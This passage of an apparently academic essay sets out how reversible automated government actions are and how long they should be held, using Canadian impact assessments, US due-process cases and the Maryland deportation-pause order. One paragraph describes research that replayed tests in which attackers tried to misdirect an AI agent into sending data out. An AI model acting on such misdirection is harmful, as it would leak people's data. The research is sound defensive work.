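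The actions are easier to separate by whether the earlier state can be restored. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) classify the actions of AI agents in *Can You Undo It?* and set three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. They wrote these conditions for things like files and databases, but the conditions also apply well to government. Stopping a benefit for a week usually meets all three. An instant payment fails because the government needs the recipient's cooperation to get the money back, and publishing a medical file fails because strangers have read it. A night in custody fails because no one can give the detainee that time back, whatever records exist.

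The lowest rank includes both a night in custody and a death, because it begins at serious harm and has no upper limit. It therefore doesn't show how bad an action is. Waghmare and Sufi likewise warn against using reversibility as a substitute for severity. Even an action that the government can compensate for may do serious harm first.

### Why one category can span several ranks

Stopping a benefit can fall in the highest or the lowest rank, depending on the family's savings and how long the payments stop. Two stopped benefits can therefore be further apart in the ranking than a stopped benefit and a dismissal. The rank of a deportation also varies, depending on what awaits the person and whether the other government cooperates.

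*The Spectrum of AI Integration* (Martin, Surani and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that safeguards should match the risk of each particular use of AI, and objects to rules that require the same safeguards whenever an agency uses AI in deciding benefits. In unemployment insurance, AI might turn scanned forms into text, translate documents, group cases for scheduling, flag suspected fraud, draft a preliminary decision or decide a claim by itself. An official reading a badly scanned form will probably notice the garbled text, but if AI wrongly denies a claim by itself, there may be no official to notice the mistake. The risk may therefore vary more among uses within benefits than between benefits and another field.

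Their spectrum measures how much the software influences the outcome, but an agency also has to consider whether anyone can undo that outcome. Software that groups cases for scheduling is in the middle of the spectrum, yet if it puts a family's case at the back of the queue, the family may lose its home before anyone reads the file. Software that decides claims without a human is at the far end, but it does applicants little lasting harm if it can only approve claims.

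### Canada's four-step scale

Canada has written reversibility into its rules for government software. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts automated decisions into four levels:

| Level | Likely impact | Reversibility and duration | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software may decide alone |
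| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software may decide alone |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A human must decide |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A human must decide |

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of later amendments, kept these four steps and added the risks of the setting and the data.

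"Reversible", "difficult to reverse" and "irreversible" correspond roughly to the three ranks in the table of actions. "Likely reversible" describes how probable reversal is, not how hard it would be. More importantly, the Canadian levels tie irreversibility to duration and severity, as if all three always rose together. A night in custody is brief but irreversible. A wrong entry might stay on a file for ten years without anyone relying on it, and a clerk could then delete it in a minute.

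Departments determine the impact level by completing a questionnaire. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists separate questions on reversibility and duration, so a department can record an effect as both brief and irreversible. The text doesn't define the four possible answers on reversibility, so a department must decide for itself, and explain, whether the effects of stopping a benefit are "reversible" if the family later receives the money but has already lost its home.

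The immigration department (IRCC) chose "reversible" for software that sorts work permit applications and approves the eligibility of routine ones. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023) explains that a refused applicant can reapply within 90 days and can also go to the Federal Court. The department reasoned that the software itself would do no harm because officers issue all the refusals. But a right to sue shows only that a court can annul a refusal. If an applicant needs a lawsuit to correct a mistaken refusal, it is reversible only by costly process, and a job offer may expire before the court rules.

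Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* also rates as "reversible" the effects of a model that sorted old recalculations of unemployment benefit. In the worst case the department foresaw, claimants would miss out on a median of $300 and an average of $900. The same rating therefore applies to losing a few hundred dollars on an old claim and to losing permission to work.

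The harm of waiting is even easier to overlook. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared IRCC's assessment of a system that sorts visitor visa applications with what applicants wrote on Reddit, and concluded that the assessment does not adequately capture the harm of delay. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports that delays disrupt weddings, pregnancies and job offers, while the department rates the impacts as moderate and reversible at most. A visa granted after a wedding can't make up for missing it. People who post about their visas may be more frustrated than the average applicant, though, so the posts can't be used to tell how common such losses are.

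Reversibility also has limited weight in the result. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The impact questions, including those on reversibility, are worth up to 52 points, or 31% of the total. A system that scored all 52 and nothing elsewhere would be in Level II, where the 2023 directive allows fully automated decisions. Real systems also score points on other questions, but an irreversible effect alone doesn't put a system in a high level. An earlier version of the Secretariat's page distinguished the levels by reversibility and duration.

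A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring answer, so an action whose effects nobody has studied counts as reversible. Waghmare and Sufi instead put any action their software doesn't recognize in the most irreversible class. Their default seems safer for software that can dismiss or detain people, though it would also hold up many harmless actions.

Ratings would still require judgment even with better definitions. Sufi, with help from an AI system, reviewed 148 ratings in the pair's own draft list. Only 75 of his ratings matched the draft, and 67 were more severe. Some ratings differed because of assumptions about who might have seen a change and who could reverse it. Canada at least requires departments to publish their answers, so outsiders such as Das and colleagues can dispute them.

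### When mistakes arrive faster than corrections

An action can also move down the ranking after it has taken effect, for example because of a backlog of other people's mistakes.

Suppose a script wrongly stops 10,000 benefits overnight and the agency can correct 200 a working day. Correcting them all takes 50 working days, or ten weeks. Although every family suffered the same mistake, the first get their money back the next day while the last wait ten weeks, by which time some may be facing eviction.

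If the script keeps running and makes 150 new mistakes a day, the backlog shrinks by only 50 a day and takes 200 working days to clear. At 250 new mistakes a day, the backlog grows for as long as the script runs. The agency therefore has to stop the script first.

Automation can also speed up correction. If software corrects 5,000 benefits a day, the agency clears the original backlog in two days. This worked for most tariff refunds, but it works much less well when each correction needs a hearing.

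The Canadian model for unemployment benefit was meant to clear a backlog of this kind. It predicted whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department could then close the claims that needed no change and give priority to the rest. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a follow-on system, also intended to free officers for the cases with the most significant effects.

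Employment and Social Development Canada said that a claim had about a 10% chance of changing and that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If that means nine in ten of the claims the model marked "no change" needed none, the department would have done about as well by closing claims at random. If it means the model found nine in ten of the unchanged claims, the model may have been much more useful. An agency needs to know which meaning is correct before it relies on such a model, because wrongly closing a claim leaves the original mistake in place and makes it harder to find.

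### How the chance of recovery falls with time

Suppose, again as an illustration, that each week 3% of the cases an agency could still correct become unrecoverable. After one week 97% are left, and after two weeks 97% of those, or about 94% of the original number. The share left after *t* weeks is 0.97 multiplied by itself *t* times:

share still recoverable = 0.97^*t*

Half the cases are lost by week 23, and only about 40% remain recoverable after 30 weeks.

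At this rate, about 1,400 of the 10,000 benefits in the backlog become unrecoverable before the agency reaches them if it works through them in order at 200 a day. At 5,000 a day, only about 90 do. The lower reversal capacity accounts for all of the roughly 1,300 additional losses.

A steady 3% doesn't fit most real cases. Losses often come at particular moments, such as when the rent is due, a legal deadline passes or the agency gives a vacant post to someone else. A leaked file may become impossible to recall within an hour. Detention differs because each extra day is permanently lost. An agency could estimate its own pattern by sampling old mistakes of different ages and checking how many it could still fully correct.

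Late restoration can also harm someone else. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what others had written since. They had better results with a method that compared the versions and left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. Reinstating a fired biologist after a year may similarly displace the person who took over her post. The agency could create a second post instead, which protects both but adds to the reversal cost.

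### When one act triggers another

Sharing a home address may be fairly easy to correct until someone acts on it, so the same disclosure can rank differently for different people. Suppose one agency wrongly sends 1,000 addresses to another. Officers use 50 of them to make arrests, and ten of the people arrested are deported before a court can rule. Deleting the file may be enough for most of the other 950 if nobody has copied it. The 40 people still in custody need to be released, and the ten who were deported need a way to return.

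Correcting the error also gets harder as control passes from the agency holding the file to a jail and then to a foreign government. An agency that discovers a wrongful disclosure should therefore find out what officers have done with the data before spending weeks certifying that every copy is gone.

Actions should be ranked by their likely consequences rather than the worst conceivable ones, because almost any stopped benefit could contribute to a death. For disclosed data, the likely consequences depend on what the recipient does with it. A statistics office that receives an address will probably count it, whereas an immigration enforcement team will probably visit it.

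Waghmare and Sufi apply a similar idea to AI agents. Once an agent has read any data, their software treats a later action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded tests in which attackers had tried to misdirect an agent. The software would have required approval before all 29 of the harmful actions they could trace, compared with 18 for a simpler rule that only distinguished reading from writing. It added nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs. All 11 extra catches came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of action. But it shows why the same action can deserve a different rank depending on what came before it.

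### Comparing money, liberty and privacy

The obvious objection to a single ranking is that money, liberty and privacy share no scale. Officials have no exchange rate for converting a night in a cell into dollars, or a stranger's knowledge of someone's HIV status into nights in a cell. Even within one kind of harm, the value of an hour in custody differed by a factor of more than 1,700 between the Detroit settlement and the federal wrongful conviction statute. People also value privacy differently. One person would pay $5,000 to keep a diagnosis private, while another has already told everyone she knows about hers.

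Much of the ranking doesn't require weighing one kind of harm against another. Whether a closed office can reopen or a deported person can come home is mainly a question of fact. Reversal cost is measured in money and hours, whatever the person has lost. Calling a harm "slight" or "serious" does require a value judgment, but people can make it separately for each kind of harm. Someone can think that an eviction and a night in custody are both serious without deciding which is worse.

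Some residual harms can also be compared without putting a price on liberty or a home. Two nights in a cell are worse than one, and a disclosed medical file does more harm if a thousand strangers have read it than if it sits in an unopened email. One action may also include all the harm of another. A deportation that begins with a week in detention does all the harm of that week, plus whatever happens abroad, and stopping a benefit is worse if it leads to an eviction.

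The objection does rule out a strict order among the never-reversible actions. The table doesn't show whether a published medical file is worse than a night in custody, and perhaps only the person affected can say. It also doesn't show how many small losses outweigh one large one. An agency with ten caseworkers may have 10,000 families waiting for $300 each and one person wrongly held in a foreign prison. The agency should probably start with the prisoner, but it will have to justify that choice by the value of liberty, because ranking by reversal cost alone would put the 10,000 refunds first.

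## Does irreversibility justify delay?

An action that nobody can undo seems to call for a wait before it takes effect, but irreversibility alone does not justify a delay requirement. The argument for one has four premises:

1. Some automated government actions are wrongful.
2. If actions have to wait before they take effect, somebody will notice some of the wrongful ones in time to stop them.
3. Stopping a wrongful action in time avoids the residual harm and the reversal cost it would have caused.
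4. Waiting has a cost, most of which usually comes from holding up rightful actions.

If these premises are true, the benefit of waiting grows with the amount of harm that cannot be undone. The disadvantages of waiting do not necessarily grow with it, so actions that are harder to undo should have a longer required delay.

If the city had written to Maria, the ice cream seller whom a script confused with a debtor, a week before cancelling her licence, she would probably have phoned to say it had the wrong woman, and she could have kept selling that summer. But the city would also have had to give notice to people who really did owe large fines, and they would have traded for another week. Whether the delay is justified depends on how often the script is wrong, how many of the wrongly chosen people reply in time, and what they would lose if they didn't.

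### Keeping an option open

Economists worked out the value of waiting in the 1970s, with forests in mind. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the French economist Claude Henry, in work published the same year, showed that delaying an irreversible decision can be best even when waiting is costly. Fisher later set out three conditions, which Sunstein quotes: the costs and benefits must be uncertain, there must be a prospect of the uncertainty shrinking over time, and at least one of the choices must be irreversible.

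Suppose an agency can save $20 million by permanently closing an overseas office. The office's work is worth either $30 million or nothing, with even odds, so closing it loses $15 million of work on average. If the agency had to decide today, it would close the office for an expected gain of $5 million. But an audit next month will show what the work is worth, and waiting for it costs $1 million. After the audit, the agency would close the office only if the work was worthless, so it has an even chance of saving $20 million. That is worth $10 million on average, or $9 million after the cost of waiting, which is $4 million more than closing the office today. Environmental economists call this gain quasi-option value, as the OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains.

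The gain from waiting disappears if the agency can reopen the office at no cost, because it could close the office today and reopen it if the audit showed that the work was valuable. The gain also disappears if no audit is coming, because the agency would spend $1 million to wait a month without learning anything new.

The original result applies most clearly to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to deport someone. Economists have disagreed about choices of degree, such as how far to cut a program. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) argue in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the result holds widely for these choices too, and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. But the value of waiting may be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which this value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than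 ordinary questions about how much the forests were worth.

A mistaken match in a government system stays on the list until somebody looks at it, whereas scientists may learn more about forests whether or not anyone is planning to cut one down.

### Hearings before and after a loss

American courts have faced a similar question in deciding when the Constitution entitles someone to a hearing before the government takes something away. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case about New York City residents whose welfare payments the city had stopped or was about to stop. One of them, Juan DeJesus, lost his payments for refusing treatment for a drug addiction he said he didn't have.

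The city's procedure already included a delay. After a caseworker and a supervisor agreed that a recipient was no longer eligible, the city sent her a letter giving its reasons and allowed her seven days to ask a more senior official for a review. She could send that official a written statement but could not meet him. She got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped, and if she won, the city repaid everything it had wrongly withheld.

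The Supreme Court held that the hearing had to come before the cutoff, because ending welfare could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". It added that someone who has to spend the day looking for food will struggle to challenge a welfare office. Stopping payments before the hearing therefore makes a mistake more harmful and less likely to be corrected. The Court accepted that the city probably could not recover money it paid to ineligible people while they waited for a hearing.

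The Court objected to the city's limits on how people could argue their case during the seven days, not to the length of the delay, although it said fairness might sometimes require longer. Most recipients could not write well enough to argue on paper, so they needed to speak to the official who would decide and to question the witnesses against them. A month's delay with the same paper review would not have met that objection.

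Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the U.S. Supreme Court let the government stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. It said that a claim to an earlier hearing rests on the idea that a later one cannot give full relief, which is close to saying that the loss must be irreversible. It then named three factors for deciding how much procedure someone is due:

- the private interest at stake
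- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards

The Court thought that people on disability benefits were usually less desperate than people on welfare, because eligibility did not depend on financial need. It also thought that doctors' reports made mistakes less likely and that people could respond to them adequately in writing. It warned that if the government had to keep paying everyone until a hearing, the money might come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

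According to Justice William Brennan's dissent, after George Eldridge's benefits stopped, a lender foreclosed on his family's home and creditors repossessed their furniture, leaving Eldridge, his wife and their children to sleep in one bed. The majority acknowledged that a recipient whose benefits were wrongly stopped could wait more than a year for a decision after a hearing, but it designed the rule for typical cases. A rule for a large program has to do that to some extent, but the harm of losing benefits varies so much between families that a rule based on the average will give the worst-hit too little protection.

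### Posner's formula

The Supreme Court did not explain how to combine its three factors. In the Seventh Circuit's *American Hosp. Supply Corp. v. Hospital Products Ltd* (1986), Judge Richard Posner proposed a way to combine similar ones when a court considers a preliminary injunction. A manufacturer of surgical staplers had dropped its American distributor, which sued to keep the contract alive. Posner reasoned that a judge who has to act before hearing all the evidence should choose the course that minimizes the cost of being wrong. She should grant the injunction if

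P × *H*ₚ > (1 − P) × *H*_d

*P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and *H*_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. Suppose the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and would irreparably lose $100,000 without an injunction, while the defendant would irreparably lose $50,000 with one. The expected cost of refusing is $40,000 (40% of $100,000) and the expected cost of granting is $30,000 (60% of $50,000), so the judge should grant the injunction even though the plaintiff will probably lose the case.

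Posner wrote that the formula summarized what judges already weighed and was "not offered as a new legal standard". The law professor Linda Mullenix still objected. In *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, she called the effort to turn procedure into formulas an "abomination in theory and practice". Courts in Posner's circuit now use a looser version. According to the Chicago Bar Association's *There Is a Better Than Negligible Chance You Are Invoking the Wrong Standard* (2020), a plaintiff must show that she is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm before the judge weighs the harms on a sliding scale. A plaintiff with a 40% chance of winning might now fail at the first step.

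A judge can use Posner's formula to decide whether to put an action on hold, but not for how long, because an injunction normally lasts until the case ends. A delay requirement also applies before a judge has heard from anyone, so it can't depend on one person's chance of winning. Whoever sets the delay has to use the error rate for that kind of action and estimate how quickly somebody will find the errors.

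### A model of the best delay

A simple model can combine these quantities. Suppose every action of a certain kind has to wait *D* days, and let

- *p* be the chance that an action is wrongful
- *H* be the residual harm plus the reversal cost if a wrongful action takes effect
- λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the daily detection rate
- *c* be the average cost of holding an action for one day.

The chance that a wrongful action is still unnoticed after *D* days is exp(−λ*D*), where exp is the exponential function. If λ is 0.2, somebody notices about 18% of the remaining wrongful actions each day, so 37% of them are left after five days and 14% after ten. The expected cost per action is

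cost = *cD* + *pH* · exp(−λ*D*)

The first term is the cost of waiting, which rises by *c* every day. The second is the expected harm from wrongful actions that nobody stops, and it falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Another day is worthwhile as long as it prevents more harm than it costs. At day *D*, the second term is falling at a rate of λ*pH* · exp(−λ*D*) a day. The best delay is the one at which this rate has dropped to *c*:

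λ*pH* · exp(−λ*D*) = *c*

*D* = ln(λ*pH*/*c*) / λ

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If λ*pH* is no greater than *c*, even the first day of delay does at least as much harm as it prevents, so the best delay is zero.

Suppose 5% of actions are wrongful, so *p* is 0.05, and harm is measured in units of the harm from one day's delay, so *c* is 1. If *H* is 400 and λ is 0.2, then λ*pH* is 0.2 × 0.05 × 400, or 4. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and dividing that by 0.2 gives a delay of about seven days.

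| Harm from a wrongful action (*H*) | Best delay if λ = 0.2 | Best delay if λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | None |
| 400 | About 7 days | None |
| 10,000 | About 23 days | About 115 days |

The best delay rises much more slowly than the harm because checking catches most mistakes early. In the middle column, the best delay for an action that does 25 times as much harm is only about three times as long, and each further doubling of the harm adds three and a half days. By day 23, only one wrongful action in a hundred is still unnoticed, so a longer delay would hold up every rightful action to catch very few more mistakes.

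The detection rate makes a larger difference. When it falls to a tenth of its earlier value, the seven-day delay is no longer worthwhile and the 23-day delay grows to 115 days, by which time a tenth of the wrongful actions are still unnoticed. For the most harmful action in the table, the expected cost is 500 with no delay. With the best delay, it is about 165 under slow checking and about 28 under faster checking. If the agency could raise λ to 2, catching about 86% of mistakes within a day, the best delay would be three and a half days and the expected cost about 4.

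An agency that needs a very long hold may need it only because its checks are slow. Spending money to speed them up would often be better than making people wait longer.

These results depend on a steady detection rate, but real checks are less regular. If an official reads every file on day five and nobody looks again, the hold should end on day five, or there should be no hold if the review isn't worth the wait.

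### When waiting does irreversible harm

The model treats waiting as a steady daily loss, but waiting can do irreversible harm. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argued that sometimes every option risks such harm, and that precautions may cause it. The later essay on environmental harm gives an example from American forests. If a court closes a logging road to protect the trees, nobody can remove the diseased ones, and the infection may spread. Courts that normally favored stopping such projects made an exception for cases like this. *Goldberg* likewise cites a 1908 decision that let officials seize unfit food before any hearing, since people might eat it in the meantime.

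Delay can also harm people who are not part of the dispute. Justice Hugo Black warned in his *Goldberg* dissent that if officials could not easily remove people from the welfare rolls, they would investigate new applicants for longer before admitting them, leaving some destitute in the meantime.

These examples show that irreversible actions shouldn't always wait. Sunstein notes that the Supreme Court rejected a similar rule in 1987, when it refused to presume irreparable harm in environmental cases. But the examples are consistent with the argument for delay, because its fourth premise already accounts for the harm of waiting. If a day's wait for the most harmful action in the table does 25 units of harm instead of 1, the best delay falls from 23 days to seven. At 100 units, the action should go ahead immediately.

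The harm from a delay also depends on who bears it. If an agency delays stopping a benefit, the family keeps receiving money and the taxpayer bears most of the cost, but if it delays a new benefit for extra checks, the family goes without. The argument for delay is therefore stronger for cutoffs than for approvals, even if the monthly payment is the same. Sunstein similarly warns that under environmental rules, the people who pay to keep society's options open may be those who can least afford it. A pause before deportation also harms a person far more if she spends it in a cell, so an agency that releases her can more easily justify a longer check.

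### Holds that catch nothing

The second premise is the weakest, because a delay does not make anyone check the decision. If nobody checks, λ is zero and the best delay is zero however harmful the action is, since a hold only makes people wait. Michigan's unemployment software gave workers ten days to reply to its questionnaire, but this did little for those who never saw it. By contrast, the CDC withdrew its mistaken layoff notices so quickly that it hardly needed the 60-day notice period.

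Whether anyone notices a mistake depends partly on its cause. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) explains that an automated decision can go wrong because the data about the person is inaccurate, the software misstates the law, its training data is biased, or an official misreads its recommendation. A person who receives a notice can often spot a false fact about herself, such as a job she never had. She is less likely to spot a legal error unless the notice explains the rule, and she may have no way to detect biased training data. Landau and colleagues therefore recommend telling the public about a system before an agency adopts it, so that others can challenge its general faults before it harms many people.

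Suppose half of the wrongful actions go unnoticed during a hold, however long it lasts, and λ is 0.2 for the rest. For the most harmful action in the table, the best delay is still about 20 days, but the expected cost rises from 28 to about 275. Nearly all of that cost comes from the unnoticed mistakes, which a longer hold would not reduce.

Landau and colleagues also point out that people on low incomes find it especially hard to challenge decisions, because they often can't pay a lawyer and free legal services have little capacity. They often also have the most to lose if a benefit stops. A hold that relies on their objections will therefore tend to work worst where *H* is highest, so the agency has to do some of the checking itself.

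The same problem affects harm after the hold, because *H* is based on the best available correction and an agency will not correct a mistake that nobody reports. If a clerk could restore a $300 benefit in five minutes but most families never appeal, most of the losses will be permanent in practice. When setting a delay, an agency should count the harm it expects to remain, even if someone could have corrected it. Some actions that look easy to reverse would then deserve a hold, provided that somebody checks them.

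### Error rates

A critic might say that an agency should focus on how often its software is wrong instead of classifying harms. The model gives this view some support, because the best delay depends on the error rate *p* multiplied by the harm *H*, so doubling either has the same effect. A fairly correctable action with a high error rate may need a longer delay than an irreversible one that software almost always gets right.

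But agencies often don't know their error rates. In *Mathews*, the two sides' figures for how often officials reversed decisions against claimants ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure covered only people who had lost a first review and appealed again. The low one covered all decisions against claimants but left out those that officials had already corrected at that first review. Neither could include mistakes that nobody challenged. With *H* at 400 and λ at 0.2, an error rate of 3.3% would justify a hold of about five days, and 58.6% about 19 days.

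Irreversibility is often easier to judge in advance than the software's error rate. An agency knows before using any software that a deportation will be hard to reverse, but it may need months of appeals to learn how often the software picks the wrong person. Until then, the agency can reasonably base the delay on the likely harm, then shorten it if the software proves accurate.

Improving accuracy is still better than lengthening the delay. If the error rate for the most harmful action falls from 5% to 0.5%, the best delay halves and fewer people need protection from mistakes. Greater accuracy also prevents some mistakes that no delay would catch. If an error rate is close to the 85% in Michigan's automated fraud findings, the agency should turn the software off.

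### Harms that resist pricing

The model requires a number for *H*, and many people would refuse to assign one to a night in a cell or a lost home. But something can be irreplaceable without being infinitely valuable, like the tigers in Sunstein's essay. If *H* were infinite, the best delay would also be infinite for any action with even a tiny chance of being wrongful, so the government could never detain anyone.

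Disagreement about the harm of a wrongful action also has little effect on the model's best delay when checking is fast. Suppose one official considers the harm equal to that of 5,000 days of waiting and another considers it equal to 20,000. At a detection rate (λ) of 0.2, their best delays are about 20 and 26 days, a difference of about a week. The disagreement matters much more if checking is slow. At a detection rate of 0.02, their best delays would be 69 days apart.

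An agency that chooses how long to hold an action is weighing the harm of a wrongful action against the harm of delay, even if it refuses to name a figure. With the table's error rate and the faster checking, choosing a seven-day hold treats a wrongful action as about 400 times as harmful as a one-day delay. If officials think that figure is far too low for an eviction, they have a reason to lengthen the hold or improve the checking.

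## Matching the length and kind of delay to the action

A hold catches mistakes only if somebody looks for them, so the kind of delay matters at least as much as the length. The kind of delay determines who checks the action, what they can see and whether they can stop it.

### Six forms of delay

A fixed hold delays an action for a set number of days. This gives the agency time to check its own work, so it is suited to catching mistakes that show up in government files. Before a deportation flight, for example, an official who did not draw up the passenger list could compare each name with the immigration courts' orders. That check would probably have kept Kilmar Abrego Garcia off the plane to El Salvador.

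An agency can notify the affected person, let her check its facts about her, and require an official to read her reply before the action goes ahead. Notice works well for catching false facts, but it fails if the letter goes to an old address, and it is a bad idea when it would warn a thief to empty an account.

Notice to a court lets a judge check whether the law permits the action. It works best when a lawsuit is already under way, because the other side's lawyers can help find legal problems. The order requiring advance notice of IRS disclosures is an example.

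An agency can also release actions in stages, first applying the software's results to a small random group and having staff check every case in it before the rest go ahead. If the software is wrong 5% of the time, a sample of 100 has a 99% chance of containing at least one mistake. If it is wrong once in a thousand cases, the chance is less than 10%, so a sample this size usually misses rare faults.

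A daily cap on actions keeps mistakes from building up faster than the agency can correct them. If 5% of actions are wrong and the agency can correct 200 mistakes a day, it should take no more than 4,000 actions a day. A manager has to count new mistakes and lower the cap when a backlog forms. For deportations, which the agency may never be able to correct, the cap should instead be the number of files officials can properly check beforehand each day.

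Finally, an action can take effect immediately but lapse unless an official confirms it by a deadline. If the city had suspended Maria's ice cream licence on these terms for three days and nobody had checked the match, she would have been back at the lake on the fourth day. The deadline protects people only if the official examines the evidence before confirming the action. This approach does not work for disclosing data, because the recipient will still know the address after the permission lapses.

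### Two business days in Maryland

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland adopted a short hold on deportations in *Standing Order 2025-01* (2025). Whenever somebody filed a habeas petition for a detained immigrant, the order barred the government from removing that person from the continental United States or changing their legal status until 4 p.m. on the second business day after the filing. This gave a judge time to read the petition, determine whether the court had power to hear it, and decide whether to extend the hold.

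*Memorandum Opinion* (Cullen, 2025) reports that petitions had been arriving at night, at weekends and on holidays, and that judges had struggled to find out where the petitioners were. The order had paused about a dozen deportations by July, according to *Judge is skeptical of DOJ lawsuit against entire Maryland federal bench* (Rizzo).

On 24 June the government sued the court, its clerk and all 15 of its judges. In its *Complaint* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025), it objected that a petitioner got the pause automatically, however weak his claim and even if he had not asked for one. It noted that under *Nken*, a pause in removal is not a matter of right. It also argued that Congress had sent challenges to removal orders to the appeals courts and had barred trial judges from blocking those orders.

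The government's practical objection was that a two-day pause can delay a deportation by far more than two days. Persuading a reluctant country to accept someone may take months of diplomacy, and the arrangements often come together at the last minute. If the person misses the flight, officials may have to start again, and his travel papers may expire in the meantime. The government also described a petition filed on 6 June for a man who was said to be detained in Maryland. He had reached a detention center in Texas the day before, but the court applied the pause to him anyway and later extended it.

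The judges replied that many courts pause removals automatically, including the Fourth Circuit, which hears appeals from their court. The Daily Record (2025) reported that their lawyer, Paul Clement, said at the hearing that it was "hard to see where the government's irreparable injury is".

Thomas Cullen, a judge brought in from Virginia because every Maryland judge was a defendant, dismissed the suit in August without deciding whether the order was lawful. He held that the judges were immune and that the government had no right to bring such a case. He said it should have appealed in an individual case or gone to the Fourth Circuit's Judicial Council, which can change local court rules. Cullen thought the government's objections "might well get some traction" there, but he noted that the Fourth Circuit's own pause usually lasts 14 days, which made the order's two business days look "considerably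 more modest".

In December the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rewrote the rule. Its *Second Amended Standing Order 2025-01* (2025) requires the petitioner to request the pause and to certify that he is detained in Maryland, that he needs emergency relief, and that the court has jurisdiction. The judge can shorten or extend the pause, or end it if the government shows good cause. These changes answer the complaint about the man in Texas and part of the complaint about weak claims. They also help with diplomacy, because officials with a plane waiting can tell the judge, who can then read that petition first. They don't settle whether Congress left trial judges any power to order such a pause.

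In January 2026 the government told the Fourth Circuit that the new order was "materially different" and made the case moot (Thomsen, *Trump DOJ Looks to Drop Lawsuit Against Maryland Federal Judges*, 2026). It also asked the court to erase Cullen's opinion. The Fourth Circuit refused in February, holding the case "not moot" (Bloomberg Law, *Fourth Circuit Rejects Trump DOJ Bid To Drop Judges' Lawsuit*, 2026). In March the government argued that appeals in individual cases "would not solve the problem" (Law & Crime, *How the system is supposed to work*). The court scheduled argument for 30 October, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States of America v. Russell* still listed the appeal as ongoing in November.

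The Maryland pause does little harm when the removal is lawful, and a judge has a specific task to complete before it ends. But it protects only people who manage to file a petition, and ICE can still move them to another state.

### Why 24 hours was too short

A detainee can't file a petition in time if he learns of his deportation on the way to the airport. Detainees faced roughly that situation in the U.S. Supreme Court case *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025). President Trump had invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to remove Venezuelans whom the government identified as members of the gang Tren de Aragua. On 17 April 2025, officials in northern Texas gave detainees removal notices and, the detainees alleged, told them they would leave "tonight or tomorrow".

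| Time in Texas, 18 April | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:34 a.m. | The detainees' lawyers ask a district judge for an emergency order |
| 12:48 p.m. | They ask him to rule or hold a conference by 1:30 p.m. |
| 3:02 p.m. | With no ruling, they appeal |
| Evening | A government lawyer promises no removals that day but reserves the right to begin the next |
| 11:52 p.m. | The Supreme Court forbids the removals |

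The Supreme Court acted eight minutes before the government's promise expired. Later evidence suggested that officials had already driven detainees to an airport that afternoon and then brought them back.

On 16 May the Court ruled 7–2 for the detainees, according to SCOTUSblog's *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*. It held that about 24 hours' notice, "devoid of information about how to exercise due process rights", was not enough. A detainee needs enough time and information to contact a lawyer, file a petition and pursue it.

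The government had said elsewhere that it was unable to bring back Abrego Garcia, and the detainees faced removal to the same Salvadoran prison. The U.S. Supreme Court said this made their interests "particularly weighty". The Court had used similar reasoning in *Nken*, where the apparent ease of return counted against pausing removals.

The government argued that removing people the next day would satisfy due process, and that national security required speed. It also promised not to deport the two men named in the case while their petitions were pending, and argued that the rest of the group therefore did not need a court order. The Court acknowledged the security interest and told lower courts to move quickly, but it would not let the government defeat a group claim by sparing the two people who had brought it. The Court also did not see how people who had received no notice could each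 file a petition demanding notice.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the Court had no jurisdiction. In his view, the district judge had been working diligently, had only sketchy evidence that removals were imminent, and had reasonably wanted to hear from the government first. An appeals court had complained that the lawyers gave the judge only 42 minutes, but the Supreme Court majority counted 14 hours and 28 minutes from their first request. Alito's description of the judge may be fair. If so, it supports an automatic pause like Maryland's, which would let a careful judge take a day to weigh the evidence without the people concerned being removed in the meantime.

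The Court left the appeals court to decide how many days' notice the men should get, and it left the government free to remove them under other laws. The number of days may matter less than what the notice contains. A detainee who has three days, a telephone and a list of lawyers can probably do more to challenge his removal than one who has two weeks but can't read the form he was given.

Neither case turned on how officials had picked the people to deport, so the same reasoning would apply if software had picked them.

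### A graded scheme

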